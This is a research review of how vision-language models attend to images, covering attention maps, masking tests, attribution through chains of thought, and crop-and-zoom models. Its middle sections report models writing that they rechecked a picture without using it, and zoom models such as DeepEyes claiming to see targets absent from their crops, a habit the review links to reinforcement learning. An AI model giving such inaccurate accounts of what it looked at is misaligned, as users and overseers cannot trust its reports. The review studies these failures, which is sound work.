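Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the evidence in the picture. For each layer, they compared the average attention per image token inside and outside the marked region. Early layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. They call this "seeing but not believing" and suggest that the language model's learned associations can override the picture. In one example, a model wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

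To help models use the evidence, Liu and colleagues made it stand out. Using about 100 marked examples, they found the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For each new picture, they averaged the attention in those layers, removed isolated peaks and blurred the result into a mask *e* with values between 0 and 1. They then multiplied each pixel *I* by a number that depends on the mask:

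$$\hat{I} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big)\, I$$

Setting *α* = 0.5 halves the brightness of pixels far outside the highlight and leaves the centre of the highlight unchanged. Across eight models and four sets of questions, this dimming raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed the score by less than one point in every model.

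The largest gain, 11.1 points, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it doesn't show where that model looked. Memory problems prevented Liu and colleagues from extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they made the masks for those models with Qwen2.5-VL. The four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, whose masks did not come from another family, still gained a substantial 5.5 points on average, although the main comparison did not include highlights in random places.

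### What crops and highlights reveal

Suppose a street sign reads "Mill Lane", and a model attends to the sign but answers "Hill Lane". The letter M may have covered too few pixels for the image encoder to distinguish it from an H. Or the encoder may have distinguished the letters, but the language model produced the more familiar name. Attention could be the same in both cases, because it depends on how well the sign's keys match the query, and a key can indicate that a patch contains a street name without indicating which one. Attention to the evidence therefore does not show that the model perceived it correctly, although the phrase "seeing but not believing" implies that it did.

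Cropping an image gives the model more pixels for each letter, but it also shows the model where to look and removes the surroundings. If cropping corrects the answer, any of these changes could be the reason.

If highlighting part of an image corrects the model's answer, the original pixels must have held enough detail, because a highlight adds none. This is evidence against low resolution as the only cause of such errors. But the highlight changes the image before the encoder processes it, and a darker background could help the encoder represent the letters. The original error could therefore still be a perceptual one, caused by clutter rather than too few pixels.

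To show that a model perceived the name but didn't use it, researchers would need to find the correct letters in its hidden states during the original, mistaken run. Gandikota and colleagues did something similar for skipped panels by training a classifier to recover the model's place in a strip from its hidden states. Testing a crop and a highlight of the same region on the same wrong answers would also help. Errors that only the crop corrects would probably be due to missing detail.

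Any such test should include random regions. *AnswerMap* (2026) makes this comparison. It cuts a picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows each strip to the model alone, and asks whether it contains what the question is about. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 458 of 500 TextVQA questions correctly without a crop. Adding a crop of the highest-scoring region corrected 50% of the 42 wrong answers, and adding a random crop corrected 38%, a difference of only about five answers. Random crops also spoiled more of the answers that had been right (6% against 4%), so the chosen crops did help overall. But not every corrected answer should be credited to the contents of the crop.

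### Attention sinks and the choice of map

Attention sinks, the tokens that draw heavy attention whatever the question, can make a model seem to look in the wrong place. A sink over a blank wall is irrelevant to a question about a sign, but it may still hold information. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that transformers use some tokens as registers, which collect information about the whole picture.

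Sinks help explain why studies disagree about whether attention lands in the right place. In one *AnswerMap* test, Qwen3-VL-4B points to a described object, and the researchers check whether maps from the same model highlight that point. The strip method ranked the cell with the point above a random cell 82% of the time. Raw attention did so only 38% of the time, worse than chance, even in the layer the researchers had selected as best. *AnswerMap* attributes raw attention's poor result to sinks.

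Whether a model appears to look in the right place depends on how researchers make the map. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both processed their maps in ways that reduce the effect of sinks. In Liu and colleagues' processed maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a patch with evidence ranked above one without it 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a plain average over all layers. These studies used different models and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable.

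Processing can also hide attention that matters. If the street sign is so prominent that the model also attends to it when describing the whole scene, the sign's relative attention will be close to 1, as it would be for an irrelevant sink. And if the answer depends on information in a register, removing the register from the map will hide that dependence.

### Whether attention predicts a correct answer

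Attention to a place is needed if blocking it makes a correct answer wrong. It is sufficient if directing the model there produces the correct answer, and diagnostic if it helps us predict whether an answer is correct. Attention can be needed without being diagnostic. Suppose a model reads street signs correctly 70% of the time and can never do so without attending to the sign. If it also attends to the sign in 98% of its wrong answers, knowing that it attended to the sign raises our estimate of the probability that it answered correctly only from 70% to 70.4%.

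Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharply focused attention predicts correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured focus by the entropy of the attention over the image patches, which is 0 when one patch gets all the attention and about 6.4 when 576 patches share it equally. They also counted the separate clusters formed by the strongest attention. Across 3,090 questions, neither measure correlated significantly with correctness (−0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters).

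Both measures ignore where the attention falls, so a sharp peak on the sky has the same entropy as an equally sharp peak on the sign. The result is good evidence that a focused-looking map is not a reason to trust an answer, but it does not test whether a model is more likely to answer correctly when it looks in the right place.

The relationship may also differ between kinds of question. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?". These patterns could cancel out when the questions are pooled. But focus also predicted correct answers no better than chance on POPE alone. POPE's questions ask whether a named object is in the picture, so there is no right place to look when the object is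 absent.

Hidden states predicted correctness much better. Mann and colleagues trained classifiers on them and measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. On POPE, it was 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. A classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725. These maps include where attention falls as well as how focused it is, and the score is above the 0.5 expected by chance, so attention does contain some information about correctness.

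The size of the gap depends on the classifier. A linear classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's hidden states reached 0.620, less than the one trained on attention. Across four benchmarks and three models, the hidden-state classifiers beat the model's own confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. A hidden state may also encode the answer the model is about to give, so a classifier could learn which answers tend to be wrong, much as Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers did, and predict a mistake without showing what caused it.

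A second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses the same code repository and 3,090 questions as the first and reports identical correlations. The two papers appear to describe the same experiments, so the second should not count as independent support.

Maps made by testing parts of a picture can be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, 223 of them when the object was not there. The highest score on the strip map from *AnswerMap* separated the correct "yes" answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. But this score measures how confidently the model recognises the object in a strip shown alone, so it is closer to a second answer from the model than to a record of where it looked.

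### Removing the attended region

Mann and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depends on the patches that receive the most attention. Masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They don't report masking a random 30% for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop came just from removing almost a third of the picture.

*AnswerMap* provides that comparison for smaller regions. The researchers took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly and replaced an eighth of each picture with grey. The table shows how often the answer changed on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

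| How the removed region was chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most attention, in the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Largest effect when covered alone | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Highest score on the strip map | 53.4% | 22.4% |

Removing the most-attended region affected the answer more than removing a random one when the answer was text, but not when the question was about objects and relations. In both cases, the two methods that test parts of the picture found regions whose removal affected the answer far more. Attention sinks, such as a patch of blank wall, probably account for some of the difference, since removing them is unlikely to change an answer.

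The result can be very different if researchers train the attention to find the relevant objects. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that attends to the picture separately for each reasoning step. On V\*-Bench, the complete system answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Masking the regions the module attended to most lowered accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1.

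This is strong evidence that the answers depend on those regions. But the attention comes from the added module, not the base model, and training rewarded the module for matching a reference map from another vision model. The experiment also does not show that the module carries the information used in the answer. Masking the picture hides the object from the whole system, and V\*-Bench questions are about small details, so masking the regions marked by any accurate map should greatly reduce accuracy. Testing whether the module carries that information would require blocking its attention while leaving the picture intact.

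Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate the effect of blocking attention in individual heads. Let *A* be a head's attention weight on a token, *G* the rate at which a word's score rises with that weight, and *Ḡ* the average of *G* over all the tokens the head reads, weighted by attention. Blocking a set *R* of image tokens lowers the word's score by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

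Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the street sign and 40% to the question. If *G* is 2 for the sign and 1 for the question, *Ḡ* is 1.6 and blocking the sign lowers the word's score by 0.6. If *G* is 1 for both, blocking the sign doesn't change the score, because the attention that moves to the question adds just as much to it. The attention map would be the same in both cases.

For each word, Wahba and colleagues selected the heads with the largest estimated effects. In six models, blocking the visual attention of these heads affected the word more than blocking that of heads selected in five other ways. They also found that maps for words such as "a" often highlight the object that the next noun will name. When a model writes "a horse", its attention to the horse during "a" may be preparing for the noun.

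### Directing attention to the right place

Steering gaze heads can change which comic panel a model describes, which is some evidence that attending to a panel can be enough to make the model describe it. But strong steering of random heads did about as well in the later multiple-choice test, so part of the effect may come from concentrating attention, regardless of where.

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that produce latent tokens before they answer. Latent tokens are vectors without any text, and many researchers assume that they store visual evidence. In two of the three methods they studied, the model attended to the picture more narrowly while producing these tokens than while writing the answer. Transplanting this pattern of attention affected the answers, but it was not reliably better than concentrating attention to the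 same degree on a random location. The experiment therefore does not show that the effect came from attending to the right place.

The contents of the latent tokens also had little effect on accuracy. When Guo and colleagues replaced them with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors, average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. They also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly only when it used latent tokens. They removed the latent tokens and kept only the markers that normally surround them. In most settings for the two methods with focused attention, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly.

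A map drawn at the latent tokens could therefore show the model looking in a focused way, even if that looking contributes little to the answer. The tokens may still help in other ways, for example by giving the model more computation steps. The model can also look at the picture again while it writes the answer, so it may not need to store the evidence earlier.

### Important tokens outside the object

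All these maps assume that a token represents the part of the picture where it sits. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this inside the image encoder with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They began with CLIP and recorded its matching score *s* for a clean picture and for a noisy copy, then restored a single token's state from the clean run during the noisy run. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that this recovers:

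$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and the restoration raises it to 0.27, the contribution is 0.7. Kumar S and colleagues compared each token's contribution with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object that the text describes. Across 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger models, average correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

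Their measure of overlap makes these correlations hard to interpret. It divides the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch completely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. In their main example, a token with a contribution of 0.718 has an overlap of 0.049. They present this as a mismatch, but the token's patch could lie entirely on the object. A better measure would be the fraction of the patch inside the box.

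This problem does not affect the several highly ranked tokens that did not overlap the box. Those tokens could hold background information that helps CLIP match the text, or information about the object that the encoder's attention layers moved there. Painting out the object before recording the clean run would help distinguish these possibilities. If restoring one of these tokens then recovered much less of the score, the token had probably held information about the object.

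## Do models that say they are looking again do so?

Many vision-language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and in it they often seem to look at the picture again. Some write "let me check the figure again", and others request an enlarged crop. But a model can write that it is checking a street sign without using the sign again, or request a crop and then not use it.

### Swapping the picture

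Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether a model looks at a picture again when its reasoning includes a statement that it will. The model first reasons about one picture. The researchers then replace the picture with a similar one, keep the reasoning, add a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue. If the first diagram showed an angle of 60° and the new one shows 50°, a model that looks again should correct its answer.

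Annotators made 800 pairs of pictures from four benchmarks of mathematical and academic questions, using an AI image generator to change a detail that determines the answer. After the swap, the model processes the new picture from scratch along with all the text, so all that remains of the old picture is what the model wrote about it.

The table shows accuracy on the second picture alone, then accuracy after the swap. Instruct versions are trained to follow instructions, and thinking versions are trained to reason at length before answering.

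| Model | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5%, 46.6% | 75.8%, 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5%, 61.8% | 81.8%, 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72.5%, 49.6% | 79.0%, 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 82.8%, 61.3% | 84.4%, 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 57.0%, 29.0% | 76.0%, 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 46.3%, 21.4% | 65.4%, 27.4% |

The instruct versions lost 18 to 28 percentage points and the thinking versions lost 38 to 56. (Shi and colleagues report slightly different drops, such as 17.9 and 48.3 points for the 32B model and a maximum of 60.3, because the baselines in their main table match accuracy on the first picture.) The largest model did no better than the smaller ones. The other three of the 15 models all derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of these, the two thinking versions lost 19 and 24 points and the instruct version lost 20, so training a model to reason at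 length does not always make the problem worse.

The largest thinking model's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4% when the researchers ended its turn and asked for the second look in a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." This is about the same as its accuracy on the second picture alone, so the model can read the new picture even with all its old reasoning in context.

Adding the markers of a user's turn without a message gave only 37.9%. When the model's own text included an oddly worded warning that an image check had failed, the figure was 47.8%. The recovery seems to need both a new turn and a meaningful request. The request may work partly by suggesting that the first answer was wrong. Making the same request about an unchanged picture would show how often it leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

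### How much attention the picture gets

Shi and colleagues also measured the share of attention that went to the image over the 100 tokens before and after each prompt. The table gives the scores for one layer of the largest model. They appear to be percentages.

| Version and prompt | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, own phrase | 1.42 | 2.64 | 61.3% |
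| Instruct, user's request | 1.34 | 3.99 | 77.9% |
| Thinking, own phrase | 1.35 | 2.41 | 34.1% |
| Thinking, user's request | 0.65 | 2.85 | 85.4% |

How sharply attention was focused did not predict correct answers in the single-answer tests, but here the amount of attention to the image does go with behaviour, since the prompt that restores accuracy also raises attention more. Doubling every attention weight on the image in Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8% in the thinking version and from 46.6% to 54.5% in the instruct version. The researchers did not try doubling attention to other tokens for comparison, but the result makes it likely that too little attention to the image causes part of the failure.

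More attention to the picture can't be the whole cause of the higher accuracy. The model's own phrase nearly doubled attention to the picture, so the model did look more after saying it would, but not enough to change most answers. After a user's request, the thinking version attended to the picture only slightly more than the instruct version did after its own phrase (2.85 against 2.64), yet it was right far more often. The thinking version's attention also differed between the two conditions before either prompt appeared, when the text should have been the same, so the conditions may differ in more than the request.

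These measurements suggest that the amount of attention a model gives the new picture partly determines whether it uses the picture in its answer. They don't show which part of the picture the model used, or how.

Attention to the picture also fades as reasoning grows longer. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the thinking version of Kimi-VL gradually shifted its attention from the image to its own reasoning. They divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label the remarks in each. Remarks about rechecking the picture became steadily rarer, while remarks about rechecking the reasoning peaked around the middle. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and found that the reasoning models described more things that were not in the picture. Making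 the reasoning longer reduced attention to the image further. But accuracy typically rose and then fell with length, so the shortest reasoning was usually not the most accurate, even though it paid the most attention to the picture.

Some of this fading happens simply because every new token takes a share of the attention. If a model attended equally to all tokens, a picture of 784 tokens would get 80% of the attention when there were 200 tokens of text, and 21% when there were 3,000. A falling share therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using the picture.

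When Jin and colleagues hid crucial parts of pictures behind a mosaic, the models made more remarks about rechecking, so these remarks are not just a fixed habit either. But the models still seldom declined to answer, even though evidence was missing. More attention would not fix every error of this kind. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models had to describe differences between two pictures, and some attended to the right object but described it wrongly.

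### Whether the swap is a fair test

The reflective phrase that Shi and colleagues inserted doesn't explain the models' failure to look properly. When they tried ten other wordings, the largest thinking model's accuracy averaged 36.5%, compared with 34.1% in the standard test. They also swapped the picture at points where a model had already written a reflective word of its own, such as "wait". In that test, the largest thinking model scored 35.3%, and its instruct version scored 53.1%, compared with 61.3% in the standard test. But a model's own "wait" can introduce a check of the algebra, so this second test measures reflection in general more than looking.

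A more serious objection is that pictures don't normally change while someone is thinking about them, so a model that has written "the angle is 60°" has good reason to rely on its note. Five volunteers found the important difference in every pair they were given, but they were asked to find differences between two pictures, whereas the model has only the second picture and its own text. The swap shows that the phrase "let me check" is poor evidence of a second look that could overturn the first, but it doesn't show that a second look at an unchanged picture does nothing.

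### What the answer uses instead

If a model's answer doesn't come from the new picture, it may come from the model's old reasoning. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recompute or Reuse?* with the same 800 pairs and 16 models, using for each model only the pairs it could solve when it saw each picture alone. When they removed the picture and left only the question and the old reasoning, models gave the old answer 53% to 97% of the time.

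They then deleted parts of the old reasoning. Deleting statements that carried evidence, such as measurements and deductions, made the models give the new answer 43.8 percentage points more often than deleting other text of the same length. Deleting the old final answer hardly changed which answer the models preferred. The models' answers therefore depended on the written observations that led to the old conclusion, rather than simply repeating it.

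In five Qwen models, blocking attention to the old reasoning during reflection raised the share of responses giving the new answer from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut the share giving the old answer from 39.2% to 3.7%. Prompting alone gave no reliable improvement. But with the block, about 43% of responses matched neither answer, although the models could solve all these questions without the old reasoning. Reuse of old text therefore explains why models repeat the old answer, but not every failure to find the new one. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the old answer in only 7.0% of responses after the swap, but the new one in only 22.6%.

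Even a corrected answer can depend on the old text. Fan and colleagues took cases in which a model had given the new answer, deleted the evidence from its new reasoning and let it continue. It returned to the old answer 69.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% when it had never had the old reasoning. Models also differ greatly in how often they give the new answer. Gemma-4-31B did so in 88.0% of cases, so failure to do so is not inevitable.

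### When two looks disagree

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) avoided the unnatural swap by studying unchanged pictures in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* They collected every statement that four models made about what they saw. In 42% of samples, the model made two incompatible statements in its reasoning and did not reconcile them. One model wrote that a beach sign pointed left, later wrote that all the signs pointed right, and based its wrong answer on the second statement.

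Later looks were no more accurate than earlier ones. Among chains with the same number of looks, accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point from the first look to the last. From one look to the next, a correct statement became wrong 4.2% of the time and a wrong one became correct 4.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested which statement the answer follows by taking a correct and a wrong statement from the same chain and adding both to its end, in either order. For comparison, they replaced the second with a true but irrelevant statement. In some runs they also added a hint that the two statements disagreed, without saying which was right.

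| Statements added, in order | Correct answers | Correct answers with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong, correct | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Correct, irrelevant | 89.4% | – |
| Wrong, irrelevant | 13.9% | – |

The first two rows contain the same information, so the order alone makes a difference of 62 points. The last two rows show that the models can use the earlier statement, but a later contradiction overrides it. A mistake on a model's last look will usually determine the answer, even if an earlier look was right.

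The hint removed most of this effect. It may have made the models consult the picture, or they may have relied on the rest of their reasoning, which was still available. Removing the picture after the hint would distinguish these explanations. Ma and colleagues also trained a small text-only detector to find contradictions and add the hint automatically, which raised overall accuracy by 4.1 points.

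### Replacing the zoomed crop

Researchers can use a similar swap to test whether models correctly report what their requested crops show. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, did this with DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, three models that learned to crop and zoom through reinforcement learning. They let each model work on a V\*-Bench question until it requested its first crop. They then replaced that crop with either one centred on the target (the object the question was about) or a random one that did not contain it, and checked whether the model next wrote that it could see the target.

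The last row of the table is the researchers' own model, and the last column shows the share of each model's attention that went to its first crop in ordinary runs.

| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target | Attention to the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 0.7% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 7.7% |

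DeepEyes almost always wrote that it could see the target, even when the crop was a plain black image (98.0%). On 88.0% of questions, it stated or implied an answer before the crop arrived, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. In one example, it wrote that a cart was green, then requested a crop to look at the cart. PixelReasoner gave an early answer on only 21.8% of questions, so early answers can't explain why it also wrote that it could see the target in 95.1% of black images.

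CodeV's training rewarded it for cropping the right region, yet for 87.9% of the crops that contained the target, it wrote that it did not see the target. It often zoomed in again whether or not the target was in the crop. The reward apparently taught it where to crop but not to describe the result. Checking only whether CodeV cropped the right region would therefore give a user the wrong impression of how it used the crop.

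The replaced crops don't seem to have caused these errors, since the models also made them with their own first crops. Human annotators checked whether those crops contained the target. DeepEyes claimed to see it in 87.2% of the crops that missed it, and PixelReasoner did so in 91.3%. CodeV denied seeing it in 77.3% of the crops that contained it.

Attention is also correlated with behaviour in this comparison. The two models whose statements hardly depended on the crop gave it about 1% of their attention, while the other two gave it 6% or more. But this is only four models, and PixelReasoner still reported seeing objects in black images even though it gave the crop 6.0% of its attention.

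### How zooming becomes decorative

A model's description of a crop may not match how it uses the crop, so Zhao and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without zooming. Across three benchmarks, zooming raised the accuracy of the three models by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes zoomed in for every V\*-Bench question and scored 81.8%, compared with 83.8% when it could not zoom.

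Zhao and colleagues then repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\*-Bench without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The share of absent targets it claimed to see also rose, from 51.7% to 100%, while the share of visible targets it denied seeing fell from 24.6% to 0%. They suggest that the model could answer many training questions correctly without the crop, so ignoring it did not reduce its reward, and that the model needed the crop for fewer questions as it improved.

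Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar conclusion from two models and six benchmarks. They split the gain in accuracy into a part that also appears without the zoom tool and a part that appears only with it. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without zooming. Zooming corrects 6 mistakes and spoils 8 right answers, leaving 68 correct. After training, the model answers 80 correctly without zooming, and zooming corrects 4 mistakes and spoils 2 right answers, for 82 correct. Of the 14-point gain, 10 points appear without zooming. The other 4 come entirely from spoiling fewer answers, since zooming now corrects fewer mistakes than before. In the real models, too, most of the gain was in answering without the tool, and the effect of training on zooming was mainly to reduce the harm it did.

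Choosing the right crop still matters for some models. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on V\*-Bench followed a crop of an irrelevant region. That is only about 17 mistakes, because the model was right on 88% of questions. We also can't tell how many of them the cropping caused without knowing how often correct answers followed a bad crop. In a more informative training experiment, rewarding the model for crops that contained enough evidence, in addition to rewarding correct answers, raised its accuracy by 4.1 to 4.7 points on three benchmarks.

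### Training on questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train on questions for which the crop is useful. They generated 13,000 questions, mostly about small objects in large pictures. Before using a question *q* about an image *I*, they checked whether the correct crop *V* improved the current model's accuracy by at least a set amount *δ*:

$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

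They repeated this check throughout training, because a question that needs a crop at first may not need one later. Only 22.6% of the questions they checked passed. They also rewarded the model for answering directly when it could do so reliably. For some questions they hid the evidence, so the right response was that the answer could not be determined.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, correctly stated whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for PixelReasoner, the best of the other three. Most of this improvement came from 1,000 worked examples that the researchers trained the model on before reinforcement learning, rather than from selecting questions. In these examples, the reasoning after each crop states whether the target is visible, which is exactly what the audit measures. Without the examples, the model claimed to see 96.3% of absent targets. With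 the examples but without question selection or the reward for direct answers, it was still right 91.9% of the time.

The selection and the reward had more effect on whether zooming improved the answers. On HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very large pictures, FaithTwI answered 77.3% of questions correctly with zooming and 71.5% without it. A version trained without the selection and the reward zoomed about as often during training but reached only 71.9%.

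## Which written reasoning steps does an answer depend on?

Once a model has written "the sign reads Mill Lane", it can answer the question from that sentence without using the photograph again. If we score earlier tokens only by their direct contribution to the answer, the sentence gets nearly all the credit and the sign almost none, even though the sentence came from the sign. Every token a model writes becomes an input to the tokens after it, so in a long chain of thought, evidence may pass through many sentences before it reaches the answer. These sentences can matter a lot. When Fan and colleagues deleted the written observations behind the old answer, models became far more likely to give the new one.

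### Adding up every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced VTRACE, a token attribution method that also credits the picture for what it contributes through the reasoning. It starts with a matrix of direct contributions between pairs of tokens. The score for an earlier token *i* and a later token *j* measures how far *i*'s weighted value vector points in the same direction as the whole attention update at *j*:

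$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rangle\big]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here *Δ* is the update in layer *ℓ*, *α* is the attention weight in head *h*, and *L* is the number of layers. For an input token, *f̃* is its value vector minus the average for all input tokens of the same kind (image or text), which leaves only what distinguishes that token from the others. The plus sign means that negative totals become zero, which leaves out contributions that oppose the update.

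Dividing by the largest entry gives the matrix *Ŵ*. The strength of an indirect path is the product of its links, and the matrix power *Ŵ*ⁿ adds up all paths with *n* links. For a sequence of *T* tokens, the total over all paths is

$$R = \sum_{n=1}^{T-1} (\gamma\widehat W)^n = (I - \gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

where a *γ* below 1 would reduce the credit for longer paths. Yuan and colleagues set it to 1 by default, so there is no such decay. The sum stops at *T* − 1 because tokens contribute only to later tokens, and no path can have more links than that. To get the closed form, add *I* to the sum and multiply by *I* − *γŴ*. Everything cancels except *I*, so the sum plus *I* is the inverse of *I* − *γŴ*. This saves a great deal of work, since two tokens with *n* tokens between them have 2ⁿ paths.

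Suppose an image token contributes 0.5 to a reasoning step, the step contributes 1.0 to the answer, and the image token contributes 0.05 to the answer directly. With the tokens in that order,

$$\widehat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widehat W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The image token's total contribution to the answer is 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55, eleven times its direct contribution. With *γ* = 0.5, the total would be 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.15.

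In one of Yuan and colleagues' pictures, the patch showing an officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct attribution. Counting only the strongest path raises it to 51st. Counting all paths raises it to 2nd, because many words in the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge", each carry a small part of its contribution.

Early tokens have more paths to the answer than late ones, which could favour them automatically. If every token contributed 0.01 to every later one, a token *d* positions before the answer would contribute a total of 0.01 × 1.01^(*d* − 1), or about 0.03 at 100 positions and 207 at 1,000. VTRACE's final score offsets this by multiplying a token's total contribution to the answer by 1 plus the total it receives from earlier tokens, which gives every token in this example the same score. But the multiplication also lets a patch score highly because contributions from other patches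 pass through it.

A person would expect the cap to rank near the top, so the example shows only that the map is plausible. Deletion and insertion curves are better evidence of faithfulness. On Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the indirect paths raised the average insertion score for image patches from 0.578 to 0.631 and lowered the deletion score from 0.362 to 0.327, both improvements. However, these scores track the likelihood of the entire response, so a patch can rank highly because it supports a description that is irrelevant to the answer. The researchers also kept the written text fixed. Blurring the cap can change the hidden states at the word "badge" but not the word itself, even though a model that saw the blurred picture from the start might never have written it.

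VTRACE also rescales the image scores so that patches and words can be ranked together. It measures how far the log probability of the response falls after masking the image, the prompt or both. If the falls are 2, 4 and 5, masking the image lowers the log probability by 2 when the prompt is present and by 1 when the prompt is already masked, an average of 1.5. The prompt's average is 3.5, so the image gets 30% of the credit. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods had no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens. VTRACE had seven. Rescaling alone could put more patches near the top, but removing it only lowered the insertion score for patches and words together from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470.

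### Testing one sentence at a time

Sentences are easier to interpret than tokens, and they often correspond to steps of reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a chain of thought. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, 20 chains in total, which averaged 144 sentences each.

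They measured a sentence's effect on the final answer by resampling. They cut the chain off just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the sentence in place. If the model simply wrote a similar sentence again, they left that continuation out, since it reveals little about what would happen without the sentence. With *S* for the original sentence, *T* for its replacement and *A* for the final answer, the importance of *S* is the divergence between two distributions of answers:

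$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, didn't detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

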